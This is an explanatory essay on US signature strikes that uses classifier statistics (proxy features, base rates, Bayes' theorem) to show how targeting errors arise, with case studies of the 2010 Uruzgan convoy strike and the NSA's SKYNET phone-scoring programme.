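# How proxy features and base rates turn classifier errors into lethal targeting errors

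## What does it mean to target people by their behaviour?

A signature strike is an attack, usually by drone, on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern linked to militants. The United States began carrying out such strikes regularly in Pakistan's border region in 2008, and it has attacked unnamed people on similar grounds in Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan. Officials contrast them with personality strikes, which target a specific person the government has already named and decided to kill. According to ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen*, the word "signature" apparently refers to the intelligence "signatures" analysts use to pick out a target.

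The CIA ran the drone campaign in Pakistan. For a personality strike, it tracked one person on a "kill list". For a signature strike, it watched a group on drone video and through other sources until officials were satisfied that the group was plotting or carrying out attacks on US troops or interests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011). Analysts also compared an unknown person's calls, emails, meetings and regular haunts with those of known militants, according to Engel and Windrem's *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (NBC News, 2013). The two kinds of strike differed in how much the attacker knew when it fired, but they could kill the same people. Officials said that signature strikes had killed senior militants on the list on numerous occasions, and that the agency learned who they were only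 afterwards.

### Where the United States used signature strikes

In *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes*, the policy analyst Micah Zenko dates signature strikes, which target people by their behaviour, to the first US targeted killing outside a battlefield, in Yemen on 3 November 2002. A CIA drone destroyed a car carrying Abu Ali al-Harithi, an al-Qaeda planner whose voice an analyst had just recognised on an intercepted call. Five other men died with him, including a US citizen the CIA had not known was there. The term describes the killing of the five passengers better than that of al-Harithi, because the CIA had hunted him by name for a year.

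Until 2008 the CIA could in most cases kill only people on an approved list. President George W. Bush then secretly widened its authority, and Barack Obama kept the change. HeraldNet's *U.S. drones get wider leeway to kill militants* (2010) describes the new method, "pattern of life" analysis, in which the CIA uses cameras and other sources to build a record of what people at a location do. That record can justify a missile strike. By February 2008 operators could hit a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, provided they judged the risk to civilians to be low. Zenko recounts that the requirements were loosened again that summer, to what one Bush official called a "reasonable man" standard: "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." The number of strikes rose from just over 30 in 2008 to 53 in 2009 and about 120 in 2010.

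It is uncertain how many of these were signature strikes. The Wall Street Journal wrote in 2011 that they made up the bulk of the CIA's drone strikes, as quoted by the blog emptywheel (2012). A former senior intelligence official gave Engel and Windrem a lower figure, "as many as half" at the campaign's height in 2009 and 2010. HeraldNet counted people instead of strikes. It reported that US officials said they had killed more than 500 people since the pace picked up, and that the CIA did not know the names of the vast majority or had only fragments of information about them. The figures can all be roughly right, because a missile aimed at a group tends to kill more people than one aimed at a single man. But they all come from anonymous officials, and outsiders cannot check them by classifying the strikes on their own. As ProPublica pointed out, the death of a known leader does not prove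 that the CIA knew he was there, and a strike that killed only unknown people may have been a failed attempt to kill a particular person. By one account, it took as many as 16 strikes to kill the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud.

The Long War Journal, a website that tracks strikes through news reports, classed only 2.2% of the 801 militants killed in Pakistan in 2010 as significant figures. The share rose to 5.5%, or 13 of 235, in the months after the White House tightened the rules in mid-2011. These figures suggest that the programme mostly killed rank-and-file militants, but they are not an error rate, since a foot soldier can be a lawful target too.

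The Pentagon oversaw strikes in Yemen and Somalia, according to *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will* (Becker and Shane, 2012). In the summer of 2011 the CIA opened a second campaign in Yemen alongside that of the military's Joint Special Operations Command. Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes there; the first strike in Yemen under his presidency, in December 2009, had killed two neighbouring families along with its intended target. In April 2012 he partly relented, allowing both organisations to attack people whose names they did not know, but only if those people's activities made them as important as a listed target or if they were plotting against US or Western interests. A defence official quoted in the Wall Street Journal called this "signature lite" (Entous, Gorman and Barnes, 2012). The government called the attacks "Terrorist Attack Disruption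 Strikes". Officials insisted that the criteria were tighter than in Pakistan, while Zenko wrote that the only known change was the name. The officials' account is specific enough to be plausible, but nobody outside the government could test it. In June 2015 a strike based on suspected militant activity killed Nasir al-Wuhayshi, the head of al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch. The CIA had not known he was there.

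In Somalia and Afghanistan, strikes on unnamed people can be hard to distinguish from ordinary combat. *The Three Kinds of Declared U.S. Strikes in Somalia in 2023* (2024), by the think tank New America, examines the 19 strikes and raids that the US military acknowledged there that year. Three targeted leaders, and the other 16 supported Somali or African Union forces, usually while those forces were fighting. Two of the 118 people the military believed it had killed were named leaders, close to the 2% share for the whole campaign. The people who fired did not know who most of the dead were, but a man shooting at Somali soldiers is a much easier case than a man loading a truck in Pakistan.

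The US has since tightened these rules and then loosened them. In October 2022 President Joe Biden required presidential permission for strikes on suspected militants outside conventional war zones, and "near certainty" that no civilian would be harmed (Kokotakis, 2023). Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that relaxed those constraints and widened the range of people whom commanders may target, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. US forces have also been attacking boats that they allege carry drugs. A strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026). Months earlier a senior Pentagon official had admitted that one such attack may have killed victims of human trafficking, according to *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have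 Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026). Whatever the boat campaign is called, an attacker who cannot tell afterwards whether the dead were smugglers or trafficking victims did not know who was on board.

### Whom the law allows an attacker to kill

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, does not require a soldier to know an enemy's name. Jennifer Daskal, a former Justice Department lawyer, told ProPublica that in a traditional conflict an attacker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the target belongs to the enemy force. The law permits attacks on members of the enemy's forces, and on civilians for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities, for instance by firing on troops or laying a bomb. It prohibits direct attacks on anyone else, a rule known as the principle of distinction.

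It is hard to establish who belongs to an armed group that has no uniforms or membership list. The International Committee of the Red Cross looks for a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role in the group's fighting. Davis, McNerney and Greenberg explain in *Clarifying the Rules for Targeted Killing* that someone who once joined in a hostile act and then went home may not be a legitimate target. Outside armed conflict the law is much stricter, and a state may kill only to protect life and only when capture or other lesser means would not be enough. Lawyers disagree about which of these sets of rules applied to the drone campaigns. The State Department and many international lawyers considered Pakistan's tribal areas part of the Afghan war because Afghan insurgents sheltered there, while other experts called the strikes illegal assassinations.

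A person is a lawful target if they belong to the enemy's forces or are currently taking part in the fighting. That membership or participation is the *legally determinative feature*. A drone camera usually shows only *proxy features*, traits that correlate with being a lawful target but do not make anyone one, such as carrying a rifle or visiting a certain house. "Every Yemeni is armed," a Yemeni intelligence official told Entous and colleagues, and asked how the Americans could then tell militants from other armed men.

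Sometimes, though, the behaviour on screen settles, or nearly settles, whether a person may lawfully be attacked. Davis and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, compared several strikes on people selected by behaviour. In July 2015 US forces in Somalia hit fighters who were massing to attack African Union troops. The researchers thought it reasonable to regard them as hostile combatants even without knowing their names. In February 2010 helicopters and a Predator drone attacked a suspected Taliban convoy in Afghanistan and killed at least 15 unarmed civilians. The attackers there did not know their targets' names either, and they had not seen anything that would make those people lawful targets.

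Dennis Blair, Director of National Intelligence until 2010, saw little point in killing replaceable foot soldiers when doing so caused public outrage in Pakistan. He would not discuss the specifics of signature strikes with Engel and Windrem, but he defended drone strikes in general by comparing them to combat, where soldiers under fire must decide whether to shoot back without knowing who shot at them. The comparison is weaker for a compound that a drone has circled for days without anyone firing a shot, because soldiers under fire have the incoming bullets as evidence of participation. Without that evidence, the attacker relies on probability. The law sets no minimum probability, and Davis and colleagues leave open when, if ever, a probable link to a terrorist group is enough to justify a strike.

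### The strike as a classification

Statisticians would call a judgement of this kind a classification, like a medical screening test or a spam filter. The procedure that produces it is a *classifier*, whether software, a panel of analysts or a mixture of the two carries it out. The classifier is applied to a population, here everyone covered by surveillance in a district. Each person belongs to one of two classes defined by law, target or non-target. The class is not directly observable, so the classifier uses observed features such as movements, contacts, vehicles and weapons. It combines these into a score, which for a human analyst may be only an unrecorded degree of confidence. If the score passes a *threshold*, the classifier flags the person, and an action follows.

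In these terms, the policy changes of those years differ in kind. The 2008 decision changed the features by letting behaviour stand in for a confirmed identity. The "reasonable man" standard lowered the threshold. The 2012 Yemen rules widened targeting there by letting behaviour count as it did in Pakistan. But they defined the class of targets more narrowly than the Pakistan rules did, limiting it to people who were plotting against US or Western interests or who mattered as much as a listed leader. The actual threshold is unknown because the officials who spoke about the programme would not describe their standards of evidence.

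A personality strike also involves classification, but the attacker is deciding whether a man is the person on the list. The strike can be wrong because he is someone else or because the name should never have been on the list.

It also matters whether the classifier sorts buildings or people, and the definitions below count people. In January 2015 a signature strike in Pakistan hit a compound that the CIA believed, with "high confidence", al-Qaeda was using. It killed four suspected militants and two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The assessment may have been correct about the compound, but as a judgement about the six people inside, it was wrong about at least two.

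### Four outcomes and three rates

Suppose that surveillance covers 1,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets, and that the classifier flags 125 of the 1,000. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. The *base rate*, the share of lawful targets in the whole population, is 10%. Each person falls into one of four cells, depending on whether they are a lawful target and whether the classifier flags them.

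| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True target** | True positive: 80 | False negative: 20 | 100 |
| **Non-target** | False positive: 45 | True negative: 855 | 900 |
| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Three rates follow from the table, and each has a different denominator:

- The *false positive rate* is the share of all non-targets whom the classifier wrongly flags: 45 / 900 = 5%.
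- The *miss rate* is the share of true targets whom it fails to flag: 20 / 100 = 20%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged people who are true targets: 80 / 125 = 64%.

People easily confuse the share of non-targets that a system wrongly flags with the share of flagged people who are non-targets. An official could truthfully report that the system wrongly flags only 5% of non-targets, even if 36% of the people on its strike list were non-targets. The gap between the two figures widens as true targets become rarer.

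Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the analysts demand stronger evidence, they might flag only 60 of the true targets and 9 of the others. The false positive rate falls to 1% and precision rises to 87% (60 of 69), but the miss rate doubles to 40%. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the features separate the two classes perfectly. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding, at least implicitly, how many missed militants to accept to avoid wrongly killing one civilian.

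### An error that nobody can take back

In most uses of classification, a false positive leads to further checks. A doctor follows a suspicious scan with a biopsy, and a customer whose card is blocked can call the bank. These checks catch many of the first test's mistakes, which is why people tolerate tests that are often wrong.

Operators can correct a targeting error only before they launch the missile. Officials cited by HeraldNet described days of surveillance, and strikes that operators delayed or cancelled because civilians might die. The Predator crew in the Afghan convoy attack recognised the victims as civilians after the strike was over, and remarked that there had been "no way to tell" from where they sat. A militant whom analysts miss, by contrast, often stays under surveillance, and they may flag him the next day. This difference is a reason to set a high threshold for strikes,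 although a missed militant may kill somebody in the meantime.

The person under suspicion has almost no chance to object, because he does not know that anyone is watching him or which of his habits count against him. Even a named suspect has no hearing, but officials do at least review the case against him. Becker and Shane describe video conferences in which more than 100 officials challenged the evidence on each candidate for the military's list, sometimes over five or six sessions, and dropped names when the threat seemed to have passed. When analysts know a man only by his movements, there is no comparable file for anyone to dispute.

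A victim's family and neighbours can protest afterwards, but secrecy and the logic of the method make a strike hard to challenge. On 17 March 2011 a strike in Pakistan hit a large gathering of men. Villagers and Pakistani officials said that it was a jirga, a community meeting, where local people were negotiating with a small group of militants over mining rights. Villagers gave the Associated Press evidence that 38 civilians had died. US officials replied that the men were heavily armed and had all "acted in a manner consistent with" militants linked to al-Qaeda. The villagers had disputed who the men were, and the officials answered by citing the men's behaviour, which had been the ground for the strike.

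## Why do proxy features pick out the wrong people?

Acting like a militant doesn't make a man one, so the officials' reply about the jirga doesn't settle the matter. Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025) distinguishes legally determinative features from proxy features. The article is about software that proposes targets, but the distinction applies equally to an analyst watching drone video. Carrying munitions for an armed group is a legally determinative feature, so an attacker who sees a man doing this on camera can be wrong only if the sighting is mistaken. Phone habits are a proxy feature, and an attacker who infers membership from them can get every observation right and still reach a false conclusion.

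Wolf breaks target verification into stages. The first is legal qualification, in which commanders and lawyers decide which classes of people their forces may attack, such as the active members of a named armed group. They then choose a method for sorting individuals into targets and non-targets, such as soldiers at a checkpoint, analysts with video, or software whose proposals a person approves. Next they choose the features that will count, before anyone classifies a particular person. If nobody knows where that person is, someone also has to find him and establish that the man at a given place is the man on the list, which Wolf calls identification. A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, even if the others are done well. During the Kosovo war, nobody had decided that an embassy was a lawful target, but NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it mistook the building for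 a different one.

Signature strikes depend above all on the choice of features. If a feature is badly chosen, an operator who applies it correctly will still kill the wrong people.

### Uniforms, and fighters without them

The most familiar proxy is a uniform. A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform only indicates that he does. Wolf thinks the risk of error is small enough to ignore in a conventional war, where each side can make its soldiers, and nobody else, wear the uniform. But no authority reserves rifles or pickup trucks for fighters, and civilians have their own uses for them.

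Many armed groups avoid uniforms so that their members can pass as civilians. Shoker (2018), in *Military-Age Males in U.S Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare*, quotes an article by Michael Flynn, then a senior US military intelligence officer, that describes the insurgent as "a low-contrast foe easily camouflaged among civilian clutter". An army that used no proxies could attack such people only when it saw them fighting or preparing to fight, so it would have to leave alone a commander who never touched a weapon within sight of a camera. It would also lose some useful signs of innocence. For example, small children in a car are a fairly good sign that the adults are not on their way to a battle.

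### Adding weak signs together

When no single trait is reliable, an attacker can combine several into what Wolf calls a *composite proxy feature*. In his example, analysts have found ten traits that are each only weakly linked to membership of an armed group, but someone who shows all ten has a 90% probability of being a member. The probability falls to 80% or 75% with nine traits, depending on which one is missing, and to 70% with eight. Some traits also lower the probability. In the same example, learning that the suspect is a woman cuts it to 0.1%.

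Weak signs can add up, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose one man in ten in a district is a fighter, so the odds are 1 to 9. Nine in ten fighters carry a rifle, but so do six in ten other men. Seeing a rifle therefore multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises the probability that a man is a fighter from 10% to only 14%. Ten separate traits of the same strength multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, or by about 58 in total, which raises the probability to 86%.

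That result holds only if each trait adds new information. Often several traits have the same innocent cause. Frequent changes of phone and address, which the Israeli military reportedly counted as signs of militancy in Gaza, can both follow from the bombing of one house. If the ten traits together carry only as much information as three independent ones, the true probability is 27%, but an analyst who treats all ten as independent will get 86%.

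Real targets also differ from one another, which puts pressure on commanders to lower the threshold. Some members of a group never change their phones, and others never move house. Wolf supposes that a person who matches the whole composite is a target 99% of the time, but that only half of all targets match it completely. Requiring a complete match then gives a precision of 99% and a miss rate of 50%. Commanders who cannot accept missing half of all targets will settle for a partial match.

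Suppose the group in this example has 1,000 members. Requiring all ten traits flags 500 of them and about 5 civilians. The commanders then decide to require only nine traits, and 80% of people with exactly nine are members. The looser rule might flag another 300 members and 75 civilians. The miss rate falls from 50% to 20%, and precision is still 91%, but the list now includes about 80 civilians instead of 5.

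### What the reported signatures would prove

The Obama administration never spoke publicly about its signatures. ProPublica collected the ones that officials, most of them anonymous, had described to reporters between 2008 and 2013. Heller (2013) examined the legality of signature strikes in *One Hell of a Killing Machine* and said scholars had almost entirely neglected the subject. Wittes (2012) noted in *Kevin Jon Heller on the Legality of Signature Strikes* that a draft of the article did not appear to reject the practice categorically. A single verdict on all signature strikes would be hard to defend, because some signatures would be much stronger evidence than others. The table applies the legal test of membership or participation to the main signatures.

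| Reported signature | Civilians who may share it | If correct, does it make someone a lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Assembling a car bomb, or preparing a truck to attack an embassy | Almost none | Yes, in an armed conflict, as direct participation |
| Possessing explosives | Miners, quarry workers, road builders | No, unless they are meant for an attack |
| Training at a militant camp, or running one | Relatives, captives, village guards at drill | Yes for the enemy's fighters; disputed for support staff |
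| Entering or leaving a known al-Qaeda compound | Families, traders, hostages | No |
| Consorting with known militants | Relatives, shopkeepers, elders negotiating with them | No |
| A large group of armed men | Tribal escorts, wedding guests, local militias | No, unless they belong to the enemy's forces |
| Armed men in pickups heading for the Afghan border | Traders and travellers with guards | Only if they are fighters or on their way to fight |
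| A convoy resembling that of leaders on the run | Officials, rich families, wedding parties | No |
| Being a man aged 20 to 40 | Every civilian man of that age | No |

The last entry comes from Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, who said it was the definition in use. Other officials described narrower criteria and days of surveillance, so it may be a critic's exaggeration.

Several of the signatures that sound strict contain the conclusion they are supposed to support. Officials spoke of "terrorist training camps" and "armed militants" travelling by truck. They also joked that the CIA saw a training camp wherever "three guys" were doing jumping jacks. A camera shows men exercising, or men with guns in a truck, and someone has to decide that they are terrorists or militants.

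Even at a real armed-group camp, the people who cook, drive or keep the stores may not be lawful targets. The Red Cross would usually count them as civilians, because they have no lasting role in the fighting. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that this test favours armed groups, because a state's own support troops are lawful targets at any time. The United States treats any member of an armed group as a lawful target, whatever the member does. A correctly observed cook can therefore be a true positive under the US definition and a false positive under the Red Cross's.

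### How a proxy goes wrong

Most of the signatures in the table fail because too many civilians share them. A trait helps identify targets only to the extent that it is more common among them than among everyone else. The Yemeni official said that every man in his country is armed. If so, seeing a man there with a rifle doesn't change the probability that he is a target.

Other proxies point to a person only through another proxy. Wolf points out that an attacker may use a mobile phone to find and identify a person, but the signal locates only a SIM card. The attacker assumes that the owner is carrying the card and that the owner belongs to the group. The second assumption may rest on phone records alone, which is how the US National Security Agency tried to pick out couriers. If each assumption holds 90% of the time, independently of the other, both hold only 81% of the time. Proxies based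 on "known militants" or "known compounds" have the same weakness, because they depend on someone's earlier classification of the militant or compound. If that classification was wrong, every relative and customer becomes a suspect because of it.

The examples from which people or software learn what a target looks like can also mislead them. Wolf imagines training data in which the targets come mostly from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. Software trained on it may learn to treat the first group's looks and dress as signs of a target. If an army then uses the software where the civilians belong to that group too, the software will flag them. Human analysts can make the same mistake after a tour of duty in which nearly everyone they watched was a suspect.

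Fighters who learn that the other side tracks a certain trait will also drop it if they can, while civilians who don't know about the tracking will keep it. The classifier's miss rate then rises and its precision falls, even though nobody has changed it. Anticipating this can cause further errors, because an analyst who expects the enemy to hide weapons may treat the absence of weapons as a sign of concealment, and a person then looks suspicious whether or not the analyst sees a weapon.

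Finally, the observation itself may be wrong. The CIA watched a compound before striking it in January 2015 but did not detect the two hostages inside. Records can also be wrong, for example when a database still lists a school as the military building it used to be. Better cameras and more current records would reduce these errors but would do little about the other kinds.

### The Uruzgan strike

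All of these failures except a real change in the enemy's behaviour contributed to the Afghan convoy attack of 21 February 2010. The attack was a military operation to defend ground troops, not part of the CIA's campaign. After a lawsuit, the Pentagon released more than 2,000 pages of the Army's investigation, according to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, the first part of geographer Derek Gregory's reconstruction on Geographical Imaginations. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, analyses the transcript of what the drone crew said that night. He concedes that no comparable record exists, so nobody can say how typical the case was.

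At about 3 a.m. a US Special Forces team landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, with some 30 Afghan soldiers and police. The Americans intercepted Taliban radio calls for an attack on them. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* recounts that a gunship crew saw vehicles converging in the dark a few miles to the north, and that two of the drivers flashed their headlights at 5:08. Within minutes the team radioed that its commander intended to destroy the vehicles and everyone in them. The team's air controller had already said that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage". Holder notes that the only link between the vehicles and the radio calls was that they were in the same area. The Americans had classified the travellers as hostile before looking for most of the features.

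A Predator drone flown by a crew in Nevada took over the search, while video analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same footage. The commander needed "positive identification" to attack. The rules of engagement defined this as reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military target, but the crew mostly used the phrase to mean a confirmed sighting of a weapon, in effect replacing the legal test with a proxy.

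Over the next few hours the crew interpreted almost everything the travellers did as hostile. An Army officer later said there could be "only one reason" for 20 military-age males to collect each other at 5 a.m. When the infrared camera showed cold patches on the men's chests, the pilot said that people there wrapped weapons in their clothes to hide them. A scuffle beside a pickup was interpreted as the "potential use of human shields". At about 6:15 the travellers stopped for the dawn prayer, which devout Muslims say every day. One of the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban, saying, "I mean seriously, that's what they do." By the end of the surveillance the crew had counted three rifles, and the screeners had agreed.

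The screeners had also seen children. The descriptions changed as they passed from one person to another:

- At about 5:37 the screeners reported at least one child, who was helping a man load a vehicle. The camera operator doubted that there were "kids out at this hour" and suggested "maybe a teenager". The pilot said that helping the man "means he's guilty".
- A minute later the screeners reported two children. The pilot passed this on to the ground team as two "possible" children.
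- After the prayer stop the screeners reported an adolescent, and the camera operator answered that "teenagers can fight".
- At 7:38 the pilot reported 21 military-age males, no females and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator said about twelve, the pilot radioed "early teens", and the screeners agreed on adolescents, then cut the number to one.
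- At 7:40 the controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous".

Holder observes that only the agreed words for what was on the ground had changed in those last two minutes. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that the controller later told investigators a military-age male could be as young as 13, although Shoker gives the usual lower limit as 16. Dead Wild Roses' blog post *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes an account that the helicopter crews were told only of 21 military-age males and three weapons, with no mention of adolescents or children.

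Meanwhile the convoy had stopped approaching Khod. Shortly before 7 a.m. two US fighter jets flew over, and the vehicles turned west. The controller wondered whether the convoy was trying to flank the team or avoid contact. One screener wrote to the drone crew that the vehicles were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The crew answered that the jets had spooked the convoy, and never passed her assessment to the team on the ground. When an investigator later asked the controller what the travellers could have done to prevent the attack, he said they could have "travelled north", back the way they had come. At 8:46 the helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which had been driving away for most of two hours and were 21 kilometres from Khod.

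The survivors surrendered at once. Within six minutes an observer reported women in the wreckage, and within 25 minutes someone had identified children. There were no weapons. The travellers were shopkeepers, students, people on their way to a doctor and families visiting relatives. Most were Hazaras, a minority the Taliban had long persecuted. They had met before dawn and driven together because they feared the Taliban. The Americans had counted the hour and the grouping as separate evidence, although both had the same innocent cause. They had also missed two facts that pointed strongly the other way. The cameras could not show that the passengers were Hazaras, and the screeners had reported "no females" although several women were on board.

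The Army at first counted 15 or 16 dead. Village elders named 23, including boys aged three and four, and the Army eventually paid compensation for 23 deaths. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at "up to 23", with 12 injured.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the Army's investigation, blamed the drone crew's "desire to go kinetic", or use lethal force, for distorting its reports. The crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to the published summary quoted in Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. The crew's commanding officer replied that the controller on the ground had been leaning towards a strike before the drone arrived. The transcript supports both men, because the ground team first decided that the vehicles were hostile and the crew then explained away most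 of the evidence that they weren't.

McHale recommended reprimands or admonishments for six Army officers but did not find that the strike had broken the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement. The Army later warned in guidance that words such as "flanking" can lead to unfounded assumptions about hostile intent.

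## How can a small error rate produce mostly wrong targets?

The Uruzgan strike went wrong because people misread almost every sign. But a classifier can be right about nearly everyone it examines and still produce a list of mostly innocent people, if the population is very large and contains very few targets. The best-documented example is SKYNET, an NSA program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the agency's June 2012 slides on the program, and The Intercept (2015) published them.

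The NSA's analysts had a handful of phones that belonged to couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders, and they wanted software to find other phones whose owners behaved in the same way. They scanned about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, whether or not the owner had ever contacted a suspect. The software used 80 features of each phone's movements and calls. A second presentation lists some of the behaviour that interested the analysts, such as trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, frequent changes of SIM card or handset, overnight trips, and phones that only received calls. All of these are proxy features. (Strictly, the software scored "selectors", meaning identifiers such as a SIM card's number, so one person could appear several times.)

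### From an error rate to a number of people

The analysts reported that the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of ordinary phones when they allowed it to miss half of the couriers. Out of 55 million phones, that is 99,000 false positives, the number given in Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* After the analysts gave the software more examples to learn from, the false positive rate fell to 0.008%, or 8 phones in 100,000, at the same miss rate. Few medical tests have a false positive rate that low, but 0.008% of 55 million is still 4,400 phones.

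The share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers also depends on how many couriers there were, and nobody has published an estimate. Suppose there were 1,000. The software misses half of them and flags the other 500, along with 4,400 phones that belong to other people. About 10% of the 4,900 flagged phones then belong to couriers. The other 90% are mistakes, even though the software correctly cleared 99.992% of other people's phones.

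| Couriers among 55 million phones | Couriers flagged | Others flagged at 0.008% | Precision at 0.008% | Precision at 0.18% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4,400 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4,400 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 4,400 | 36% | 2.5% |

The number of false flags is nearly the same in every row, because couriers are a tiny share of Pakistan's population in all of them. Precision therefore depends heavily on the number of couriers, which testing the software doesn't reveal. The bottom row probably overstates precision, since men in hiding are unlikely to use 5,000 couriers.

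These figures are projections. The analysts ran the software on all 55 million phones, but the results they presented came from the 500 with the highest scores. Precision among those 500 may have been higher than in the table, but nobody has published it.

### Bayes' theorem

The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, named after the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate. In a population of *N* people, *N* × *b* are targets, and the classifier flags a share (1 − *m*) of them. The other *N* × (1 − *b*) are non-targets, and it flags a share *f* of those. Precision is the number of targets flagged divided by the number of people flagged. *N* appears in every term and cancels out:

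precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

With 1,000 couriers among 55 million phones, *b* is 1 in 55,000, or about 0.0018%. The formula gives 0.0009% / (0.0009% + 0.008%), which is again about 10%. It also implies that, when targets are rare, most flags are wrong unless the false positive rate is smaller than the base rate multiplied by the share of targets the classifier finds. Here that product is about 0.0009%, and the false positive rate of 0.008% is nearly nine times as large.

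Ignoring *b* is called the base-rate fallacy. The Reasoner's *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) accuses the NSA of committing it and cites the textbook case of an HIV test that is 99% accurate. If one person in 1,000 is infected and everyone takes the test, only about 9% of those who test positive have the virus.

A second way of writing the theorem separates the strength of the evidence from the base rate. The *likelihood ratio*, (1 − *m*) / *f*, is the share of targets that the classifier flags divided by the share of non-targets that it flags, or how many times more likely a target is to be flagged than a non-target. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The rifle in the earlier example had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. SKYNET's was 0.5 / 0.00008 = 6,250, which is very strong evidence by ordinary standards. But the odds that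 a random phone belonged to a courier started at 1 to 54,999, so a flag raised them only to 6,250 to 54,999, or roughly 1 to 9.

Suppose a commander wants to be 95% sure that a flagged person is a courier, which means odds of 19 to 1. The odds before flagging are 1 to 54,999, so the flag needs a likelihood ratio of 19 × 54,999, or about 1 million. SKYNET's ratio was less than a hundredth of that. Catching more couriers would barely have helped. Even if SKYNET had missed none, its ratio would have been only 12,500 and its precision 19%. To reach 95% while still missing half the couriers, it would have had to cut its false flags across the whole country from 4,400 to about 26.

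### One in a hundred of whom?

Even careful work on targeting can easily use the wrong denominator. Wolf first defines the rate of false positives as the share of non-targets who are classified as targets, which is the standard statistical definition. In his calculations, however, he uses the share of flagged people who are non-targets. In his example of the complete match, which gave a precision of 99%, he puts the rate of false positives at 1 in 100.

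Suppose a town of 100,000 people includes 1,000 fighters, and a classifier misses half of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 100 civilians, its list contains 500 fighters and 990 civilians. If instead 1 in 100 people on the list were civilians, it would contain 500 fighters and about 5 civilians.

The slip affects Wolf's legal argument, in which an army must take an extra precaution if the civilian lives it would save outweigh the military cost. Wolf argues that halving the error rate does much less good when the rate is 1 in 100 than when it is 2 in 10, so an army with the lower rate may be allowed to skip the precaution. That makes sense for a list with five civilians on it, but a commander who applied the same reasoning to a test result of "1% false positives", measured on civilians, could decide that it wasn't worth taking 495 civilians off the list. The 10% error that reporters attributed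 to Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people in Gaza, also means little without its denominator.

### How the NSA measured its error rates

All of these calculations take the NSA's error rates as given, but the rates came from an experiment with seven courier phones. For each phone, the analysts trained the software to distinguish the other six from ordinary Pakistani phones, then checked how highly it scored the one they had left out. For comparison, they used 100,000 random phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers.

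The analysts' first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored each phone by its closeness to that average. In early trials it had error rates of 10 to 20% at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false positive rate. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had never left Pakistan and Afghanistan, presumably because the earlier comparison had included people who were easy to tell from couriers. A classifier's false positive rate depends on which innocent people the testers include. When set to miss half the couriers, this detector flagged 20% of the random phones, which would be 11 million phones across the country.

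The analysts then switched to a *random forest*, which combines the answers of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. That cut the false positive rate sharply, to 0.18%, or about 180 of the 100,000 random phones, but the figure depends on where a few couriers happened to rank. A threshold can't miss exactly half of seven phones, so in practice it must have been close to the middle courier's score. If that one man had travelled a little less, the false positive rate might have been several times higher. The seven were also couriers the United States had already found. More careful couriers may use their phones quite differently, and the experiment contained no information about them.

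Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test when the news site Ars Technica showed him the slides. He said there were very few "known terrorists" to train and test the software with, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment was "completely bullshit". Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported on this basis that the agency did not appear to have tested SKYNET on new data. That is wrong for the courier phones, since the analysts held each one out, but Ball's objection may apply to the random phones. The slides don't show whether the analysts counted false alarms among the same 100,000 phones they had trained on. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so reusing them would make the false positive rate look much lower than it was.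 Ball's point about the small number of examples holds either way.

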